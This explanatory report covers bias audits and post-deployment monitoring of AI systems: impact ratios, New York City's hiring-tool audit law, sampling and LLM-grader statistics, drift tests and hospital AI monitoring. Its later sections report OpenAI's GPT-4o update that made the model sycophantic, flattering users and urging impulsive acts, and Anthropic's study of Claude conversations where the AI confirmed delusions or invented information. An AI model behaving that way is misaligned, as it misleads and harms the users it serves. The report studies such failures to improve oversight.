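| – candidates they took from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found afterwards | 0.88 |

An audit using the four-fifths rule would have failed the AI but passed the final selection of people contacted. The figures are weaker evidence that combining people and AI makes recruitment fairer, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the difficulty and industry of the job, so the 0.81 and the 0.85 come from different sets of jobs. The ratios also cover everyone with an available CV, not equally qualified candidates. Differences between occupations do not seem to explain the whole gap, though, because men were over-represented in 85% of the 87 job categories.

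An overall figure can also hide gaps between types of job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.79 in mid-salary jobs and 0.76 in full-time jobs.

### People missing from the figures

All these calculations assume the office knows which group each applicant belongs to. Many people leave questions about this blank, and some organisations don't ask. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender in 2021, to keep recruiters from taking them into account. This may well have prevented some bias, but it also made bias harder to measure. Kaya and Bogers had to infer most of the missing genders from first names. That worked very well for gender in Denmark, but would probably work much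 less well for ethnicity.

An office that doesn't want to guess can calculate how much the missing answers might matter. If x applicants did not state their group, Gerchick and colleagues find the extremes by supposing that all x belong to the group in question:

approvals / (applicants + x) ≤ approval rate ≤ (approvals + x) / (applicants + x)

Group B had 90 approvals among 400 applicants. If there were also 100 applicants whose group is unknown, group B's approval rate could be anywhere from 18% to 38%. With group A's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. The range is so wide partly because the formula allows for the office having approved all or none of the 100. In practice, the office knows how many it approved. If it approved 25, group B's rate is between 90/475 and 115/425, which narrows the ratio to between 0.63 and 0.90.

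Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss bias against people who share two. Suppose the office approves 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in group A, but 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in group B. The approval rate is 30% for men, for women, for group A and for group B, so every impact ratio is 1. Yet the office approves women in group A half as often as women in group B. Checking such combinations soon leaves small samples, and the extra comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm. An office that makes 20 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm even if it treats everyone alike.

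People who were refused are the hardest to count when nobody sees their true outcome. A bank finds out whether borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have. If the grants office followed up only the people it paid, the "same calibration" version of group B would look fair, with 80% of approved applicants entitled in both groups. The office would not know about the 10 entitled people it refused in group A or the 15 in group B. Training on such data can make the problem worse. Jobindex trained its recommender on feedback from the candidates its recruiters had contacted, so the training data included no feedback from the people they had passed over.

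The grants office can remedy this by having the panel decide a random sample of refused files from each group. A bank cannot learn from a file whether someone would have repaid, but it could lend to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and accept some losses to find out.

### Changing only the name

A gap between real groups could always reflect some relevant difference between the applicants. A *paired test* removes this doubt by giving the model the same file twice, with only the name or another sign of group membership changed. Researchers have long run such tests on human recruiters. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments in which otherwise identical CVs fared better under a man's name than a woman's, or under a white-sounding name than an African-American one. Language models are easier to test because they have no memory of the file from one separate session to the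 next.

Suppose the office runs 500 closed files through its model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The recommendation stays the same in 470 files. In 22 files the model recommends approval only under the group A name, and in 8 only under the group B name. If the name made no difference, the 30 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The model recommends 14 fewer approvals under the group B names, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. A comparison of 500 real applicants from each group would usually miss a gap that small.

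A language model can also give different answers to the same file, so the office should run some files twice under the same name to estimate how many of the 30 changes are noise. It should also use several names for each group, since a single name may suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity.

A good result on a paired test is evidence only about the signal that the office changed, such as the name. A model that misreads irregular earnings would treat both names alike, but it would still harm group B if more of that group were self-employed. Recruiters on Jobindex contacted women less often than men even though the search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender. A paired test of the model also does not measure bias in the officials' decisions. The office can test officials with the same files, provided that no official sees both versions of a file.

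### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the tools. The city's rules took effect in July 2023. The summary must include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with the number of people whose group is unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that it doesn't require employers to act on a disparity they find.

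For tools that give candidates a score, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but those men score in the 90s and those women in the 60s. The impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews everyone who scores over 80 will interview only men.

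Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 in the first six months. According to *Applied and Filtered*, *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that about 5% had posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, and by November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. These audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

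These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this test. An employer whose recruiters nearly always follow the score can still claim that it is one factor among several. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools altogether because of the law.

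The audits that were published are hard to interpret. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. *Null Compliance* had found 96% of individual ratios above 0.8, but the two findings need not conflict. Its 13 reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, so at that rate an average report would still include about one low ratio.

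Missing data could change these results considerably. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios they could check might really be below 0.8, under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random-number function. The rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). A company could therefore comply without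 measuring what its recruiters do with the scores.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

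Complaints would be a poor way to find violations even with a working hotline, because a rejected candidate rarely knows how the tool scored anyone else. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these bias audits, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

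The department has since gained money, staff and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale names algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The law takes its race and sex categories from a yearly report that large US employers must file with the EEOC. The EEOC voted to end that requirement on 8 December 2026, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), so the city may have to write its own definitions.

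## Monitoring a system in use

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit once a year. If a tool began to misread CVs a week after its audit, the law wouldn't require another audit for almost twelve months. Continuous monitoring avoids this gap, but only if the deployer can tell a real change in the tool's results from chance variation from month to month.

There is no standard procedure for monitoring an AI system in use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues found in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST (AI 800-4, 2026). They drew on three workshops and 87 papers and sorted monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service stays up), human factors (how people and the system interact), security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects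 on society. The grants office's main question, whether the model's recommendations are still right, falls under functionality.

### Logs and a baseline

For each file, the office should keep the documents as the model received them, the model's version and settings, its recommendation and reasons, whatever the official changed, and the final decision. The version is easy to forget, but if the provider replaces the model and the log doesn't record it, the office may see its error rate jump without knowing why.

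These logs contain people's bank statements, so the office has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them. Removing names may not be enough, because time stamps and details of activity can still help identify someone. The logs also miss AI use outside the office's systems. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about staff who use AI services on personal devices. If an official pastes a tenancy letter into a chatbot on her own phone, the office has no record of it.

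The office next needs a baseline error rate. Suppose in the first months the panel decides 400 randomly chosen files afresh and finds the model was wrong on 20. The baseline is then 5%, with a 95% interval from 3.3% to 7.6%, so a later reading of 7% might reflect no change. The office also needs separate baselines for groups whose error rates it knows to differ, here about 1% for applicants on wages, pensions or benefits and 20% for the self-employed. The gaps in current practice that Rao and colleagues list include missing baselines and missing thresholds for how far a figure may move before someone acts.

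### How many files to check

The sample should be random. Appeals and complaints are worth reading, but hardly anyone appeals against a grant they should not have received, so counting appeals would miss almost all wrongful approvals.

A random sample of 100 files a month would include about 20 from self-employed applicants, with about four wrong recommendations among them. The office would learn more about this group by drawing 50 files from it and 50 from other applicants, which should turn up about ten errors among the self-employed. To get the overall error rate, it then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all files, 20% for the self-employed and 80% for the others.

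Rare faults need far larger samples. If a fault occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance that n outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, n is 2,995. The grants office would have to check every file for about three months, or 100 files a month for two and a half years. By the same formula, if the panel finds no cases of a fault in 100 files, the fault could still affect up to 3% of all the office's files.

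Noticing that a fault has become more common also takes far more files than seeing it once. The office would need about 9,000 files to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Random sampling is unsuitable for rare but serious faults, such as a letter that reveals one applicant's details to another. An automatic check on every file, for instance for names that don't belong to the applicant, would work better.

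### Who decides what was wrong

If three panel members each spend 20 minutes per file on 100 files a month, monitoring takes 100 hours. The officials spend about 333 hours on the whole month's applications, so monitoring adds about 30% to the staff time, which is probably the main reason that offices don't do it.

In some fields, reviewers cannot tell whether a system's output was correct by reading it. A bank, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Rao and colleagues name the lack of good ground truth as a barrier to monitoring, and quote earlier work that describes ground truth as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use.

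A second language model can grade outputs at very little cost. Suppose the office has one check whether each paragraph of reasons misstates something in the file, as when the model counted an insurance payout as income. The grader reads all 1,000 files and flags 50, or 5%. But graders make mistakes too, so the office tests this one on files for which the panel already knows the answer. It catches 80% of the faults (its *sensitivity*) and clears 97% of the sound outputs (its *specificity*). The flags are a mixture of real faults and false ones:

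share flagged = fault rate × sensitivity + (1 − fault rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. Of the 50 flags, about 21 are real faults and 29 are false alarms, and the grader has missed about five faults. The formula dates from 1978 and is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Epidemiologists use it to correct for imperfect screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models.

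Uncorrected figures also understate changes in the fault rate. If the true rate doubled from 2.6% to 5.2%, the share flagged would rise only from 5% to 7%. This grader overstates the fault rate when faults are rare, but it would understate any rate above about 13%.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the office has only estimated how good the grader is. Lee and colleagues take this into account. In simplified form, their standard error is

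√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + r²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where f is the share flagged among n outputs, r is the corrected fault rate, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ sound files, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ faulty ones. If the panel tested the grader on 200 sound files and 50 faulty ones, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the fault rate runs from zero to about 6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. If the grader really clears 95% of sound outputs instead of 97%, which 200 files can't rule out, all 50 flags could be false.

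The office might do better to skip the grader and have the panel read 250 random files. If the panel found the fault in seven, the interval would narrow to 1.4% to 5.7%. On one benchmark of human preferences, Lee and colleagues tested seven graders and found none good enough to beat human labels alone. They also show that grading by model has the greatest advantage when about half of outputs are faulty. Monitoring mostly deals with much rarer faults.

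A grader is more useful for finding faults than for counting them. The panel would find about 21 faults in the 50 flagged files, compared with one or two in 50 random files. It could then read a random 200 of the 950 files the grader cleared to estimate how many faults the grader missed. Together, these steps take the same 250 readings as before, need no correction formula, and roughly halve the uncertainty compared with a purely random sample.

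The office can reuse the grader's test results every month, whereas the panel has to start again. This works only while the grader's error rates stay the same, and they can depend on which model's work it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one set of test results for two models could even lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one. If the provider replaces the grants model, the office should test its grader again before drawing any conclusion about the replacement.

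### Watching the inputs

While it waits for ground truth, an office can check whether its applications still resemble the ones in the baseline. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) mentions stability indices among the usual checks on credit-risk models. The best-known is the *population stability index* (PSI). It divides cases into categories and compares each category's share now, a, with its share in the baseline, b:

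PSI = sum over all categories of (a − b) × ln(a/b)

If nothing has changed, the PSI is zero. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a major one.

If self-employed applicants rise from 20% to 30% of the total, the PSI is (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) + (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70/0.80), or 0.054, which is too small to matter under the rule of thumb. But the model is wrong for one in five self-employed applicants, so its errors rise from 50 a month to about 69. In winter, applications for heating costs might rise from 20% to 50% of the total, giving a PSI of 0.42. If the model handles heating applications as well as all the others, this shift doesn't change its error rate.

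The PSI is also unreliable in small samples. With ten categories and 100 files in each period, it averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed. It measures changes only across the chosen categories, so it cannot detect whether a model has become worse at reading the same kinds of file. The PSI is useful for deciding what the panel should review next, but a low value does not justify ending the review.

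### Testing for change every month

An office that runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and an 84% chance in three years, even if the model never changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any such test will eventually give a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it. *Who Drifted* (2026) ran simulations in which an ordinary test compared recent results with the baseline after every observation, a practice it calls the industry standard. On its two datasets, the test gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

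An *anytime-valid* test keeps its guarantee against false alarms however often someone looks at the result. One version uses a running score that starts at 1. The office first chooses the change it wants to catch, say a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. A wrong recommendation is twice as likely at the higher rate (0.10/0.05), so the office doubles the score for each wrong recommendation in the sample. A right one is slightly less likely (0.90/0.95), so each right one multiplies the score by about 0.95. For a sample of 100 files:

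5 wrong: 2⁵ × (0.90/0.95)⁹⁵ ≈ 0.19

10 wrong: 2¹⁰ × (0.90/0.95)⁹⁰ ≈ 7.9

The score falls to about a fifth of its previous value after a normal month and rises almost eightfold after a month with ten errors. Two consecutive months with ten errors each raise it from 1 to 62.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal basis for this kind of monitoring. If the error rate is still 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. The office can therefore limit its risk of a false alarm by choosing the threshold.

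A lower risk means a longer wait. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the waiting time as the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth in the logarithm of the score per observation. When 10% of recommendations are wrong, that growth is 0.0207 per file, which gives:

| Highest risk of a false alarm | Threshold | Files checked before the alarm | Months, at 100 files a month |
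|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 145 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 223 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 334 | 3.3 |

Moving from the first row to the second delays the alarm by about three weeks, during which the model makes about 40 more wrong recommendations than it would have at its old error rate. Whether the delay is justified depends on what happens after a false alarm. The office should accept plenty of false alarms if each one means that two people spend an afternoon reading files, but very few if a false alarm means that the office stops using the model.

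How quickly the test raises an alarm depends more on the size of the change than on the threshold. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the 1% test would need only about 48 files. But if it rose only from 5% to 7%, the score would tend to shrink, and the office might never get an alarm. To detect a rise that small, the office would have to design the test for it and check many more files.

A run of good months also delays the detection of a later problem. After twelve normal months the score would have fallen to about two billionths, and the model would then have to perform badly for almost another year before the score reached 20. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 at the start of any month when it is below 1. This is a form of *cumulative-sum chart*, a method that factories have used since the 1950s. It responds to a new problem as quickly as if monitoring had just begun, but the lifetime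 guarantee no longer holds. With a threshold of 20, false alarms will be at least 20 months apart on average, but one will eventually occur. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a chart with a finite average time to its first false alarm is practically certain to give one eventually.

All of these guarantees assume that the office has the baseline right and that errors arrive independently at a steady rate. If the true rate at launch was 7.6%, the top of the baseline's interval, the score would slowly climb although nothing had changed. Real data can also be much less steady than the theory requires. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed detectors of this kind on real streams of forecasts and got an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold it tried. In its experiments, the harm came from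 the automatic response to alarms. It concludes that these systems still need a way of responding that doesn't do too much harm when an alarm is wrong, which is a good argument for having a person look first.

### Investigating an alarm

Suppose the panel has found ten wrong recommendations in each of the last two samples of 100, and the score has passed 20. The easiest explanation to check is that the measurement changed rather than the model. Perhaps a new panel member interprets "exceptional hardship" more generously. The office can test this by giving the current panel 30 files from the baseline period, without the old answers, and comparing its answers with the old ones. If a language model does the grading, the office can run a similar test by having it regrade a fixed set of files. *Who Drifted* uses a stream of such "anchor" items to separate changes in the grader from changes in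 the system.

The next check is the mix of applicants. If 30% of them are now self-employed instead of 20%, the old error rates for the two groups would produce 6.9% errors overall. The change in applicants then accounts for about two of the five extra percentage points, and the other three must have another cause. The log will show whether the provider replaced the model or someone edited its instructions.

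An investigator then has to read the 20 wrong files, because a statistical test cannot show why they are wrong. If a one-off payment was treated as income in 11 of them, the investigator has found the fault and can search the log for other files that contain one-off payments.

The investigator also needs someone with the power to act on the findings. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" asked one participant in the NIST workshops. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, similarly advises hospitals buying AI devices to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

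### Changes in the people using the system

A model can stay just as accurate while its users come to rely on it more. Suppose the grants model still gets 50 recommendations a month wrong, but over a year the officials go from accepting 60% of the wrong ones to accepting 90%. They would then accept 45 wrong recommendations a month instead of 30, and none of the tests described so far would detect the change.

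Rao and colleagues found signs that the field neglects human factors, which took up a larger share of workshop comments than of published research. Their report also lists more gaps for human factors than for any other category. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in how people behave as they get used to a system. Others said that organisations make too little use of the data they already collect on how people use their systems, and that pop-up surveys mainly reach unhappy people. These are the opinions of people who attended workshops on monitoring, so they show what practitioners worry about, not how common each problem is.

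The panel's monthly sample covers part of this gap at no extra cost, because the office can also compare it with the officials' decisions. But about five wrong recommendations a month are too few to show whether officials are accepting them more or less often, so the office would have to combine several months or add seeded errors.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

A well-known example of what can happen without local testing comes from hospitals. Epic, an electronic health records company, sold a model that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it in a study published in 2021, it scored 0.63, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rate the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50%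 for guessing. The score was far below the advertised performance.

Most US hospitals now say that they test their models locally. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of hospitals that use AI to predict such things as a patient's risk of readmission:

| | 2023, any models | 2023, all or most models | 2024, any models | 2024, all or most models |
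|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitored after launch | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

The figures depend heavily on which column is used. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives 2023 figures of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. These are much lower than 80% and 73%, but they appear to count only hospitals that test most of their models. A hospital that checks only one of its 12 models still counts towards the 79% that monitor after launch.

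*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models are not connected to their patient records. It found somewhat lower rates: 66% of hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% tested them for bias and 53% monitored them after launch. About a third of the hospitals did none of the three for most of their models, and 28% of those hospitals were also already using generative AI.

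Both analyses probably overstate how carefully hospitals check their models, because only about half of those invited took part, and they reported on themselves. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet 21% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for bias, and 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored them after launch. "Tested" can also mean different things. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% of the 25 health-system executives surveyed said they evaluate outside AI tools before using them, but their methods ranged from formal test cases to small pilots.

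Monitoring may also leave out the people best placed to notice errors. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all had involved clinicians before launch, but none reported a formal way for them to keep overseeing the system afterwards. This is compatible with the 79%, since a technical team could do the monitoring alone, and a study might not mention what happened later. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* found that hospitals also seldom track results for separate groups of patients. It gives the example of an emergency triage system that was right for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children.

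None of these surveys and reviews shows that monitoring reduced harm. The two national analyses count hospitals that test their models, but they don't report what the tests found, whether the hospitals then changed or withdrew a model, or what happened to patients. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those belonging to a chain were more likely to test their models. Such hospitals differ from others in many other ways, so comparing patients' outcomes at hospitals that monitor and hospitals that don't would not settle the question. A hospital chain could get a better answer by starting to monitor the same model at each of its sites on a randomly chosen date, then comparing how many cases of sepsis staff missed at sites that had started and sites that had not.

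## How AI companies monitor their own chatbots

A company that runs a public chatbot can rarely check how its answers turned out, whereas a hospital can look up whether a patient its model rated as low risk went on to develop sepsis. The chatbot's users ask about everything from spreadsheets to divorce, most of their questions have no established right answer, and the consequences usually come after the conversation ends. The conversations are also private, and there are far too many for staff to read.

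### Letting a model read the conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, monitors conversations with a tool called Clio. Language models read the conversations, and researchers see only counts and summaries. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that might weaken people's own judgment.

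A small model first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on written scales from "none" to "severe" and wrote short descriptions of what the user and the AI had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length. One summary describes users who asked Claude for romantic messages, including which emojis to use and how many hours to wait, and appeared to send them more or less unchanged.

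The ratings can be counted, but they cover only what someone thought to define. The summaries can reveal things the researchers didn't expect, including mistakes in the ratings. Sharma and colleagues designed one scale to catch users who treat the AI as their master, and the summaries showed that it had also flagged users who made the AI call *them* master. But a model writes the summaries too, and the researchers noticed that these were not always faithful to the conversations.

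Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating, which lowers the published rates somewhat. False alarms raise them, as they did with the grants office's grader. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, not far below the highest severe rate in the study.

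Companies also collect ratings from users, usually a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These are cheap to collect and come directly from the people asking the questions, but they only record what users thought at the time. A user who believes a chatbot's false answer won't mark it down for being false. In an *A/B test*, the company gives a new version of the model to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version. If the company assigns users at random, it can tell whether the new version caused a difference, but only in the things it measures.

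None of these methods tracks users beyond a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues could tell that someone had sent a message and regretted it only if the person returned to the same conversation and said so. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not distinguish one person who asked Claude about the same decision in twelve conversations from twelve people with a small question each. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has been working on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but so far this work covers only self-harm and harm to others.

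### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was already using test sets, user ratings, comparison tests and expert testers when it released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

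The cause lay partly in the training. OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

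Before the release, offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and A/B tests seemed to show that users liked the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for model behaviour had an entire section against sycophancy.

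OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and it chose to rely on the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The metrics were less independent than they looked, because the A/B test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well on a test of approval, however it earns that approval.

A larger test would not have helped, because OpenAI lacked an accurate way to recognise the harmful responses. Given an accurate method, a company needs about 31,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a harmful kind of response has doubled from 0.076% to 0.152% of conversations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI could easily have collected that many.

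The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the next two days, OpenAI's staff watched early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say which signals convinced its staff.

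Two days is fast, which suggests that monitoring after release can work well for a fault that changes how the model talks to many users. A fault that affected only one conversation in a thousand would probably have gone unnoticed over a weekend.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. The change to what can block a launch is probably the most important, because the old process produced a warning but had no rule for acting on it. However, OpenAI didn't set a threshold for how many uneasy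 testers it would take to block a launch.

### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

OpenAI looks for signs of *emotional reliance* on ChatGPT, where someone may be exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened attachment. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was about 1.2 million people.

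The two percentages can be compared only roughly. If attached users sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages would show the signs. They probably send more than average, which would make the share smaller. The weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same 1.2 million people appear every week or new people replace them, in which case the total over a year would be much larger.

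OpenAI warns that such behaviour is so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimate. It accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but the post doesn't give the detection system's error rates, so nobody outside the company can correct the 0.15% estimate for those errors.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had made the model much better at handling these conversations. It gave three results:

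| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from live conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | about 80% |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult test conversations | the previous GPT-5 | 94% (from 50% of responses to 3%) |
| Clinicians' grading of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement, even though they compared the update with an older model that, by OpenAI's account, was worse than GPT-5 at avoiding emotional reliance. The conversations may have differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the automated grader was more lenient. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics they graded, so some of the difference may come from cases with no clear answer.

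All three results describe the model's replies. A model that answers a lonely person better might leave that person more or less attached. To show which, OpenAI would have to publish an updated version of the 0.15% figure using the same method, and it has warned that future figures may not be comparable. It has added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models.

### Weakened judgment in conversations with Claude

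Sharma and colleagues studied a broader problem they call *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each kind of harm. They rated the potential to distort beliefs as severe when the AI confirmed a delusion or made information up, the potential to distort value judgments as severe when the user systematically left moral questions to the AI, and the potential to distort actions as severe when the user systematically left decisions across many parts of life to it.

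| | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had actually taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The figures in the second and third rows are probably underestimates, since they depend on users revealing what happened. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, so they saw nothing to regret.

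The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of conversations with Claude are about software development. Fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and 5% for health. Like the grants model's 95% accuracy, the average is least informative about the riskiest cases.

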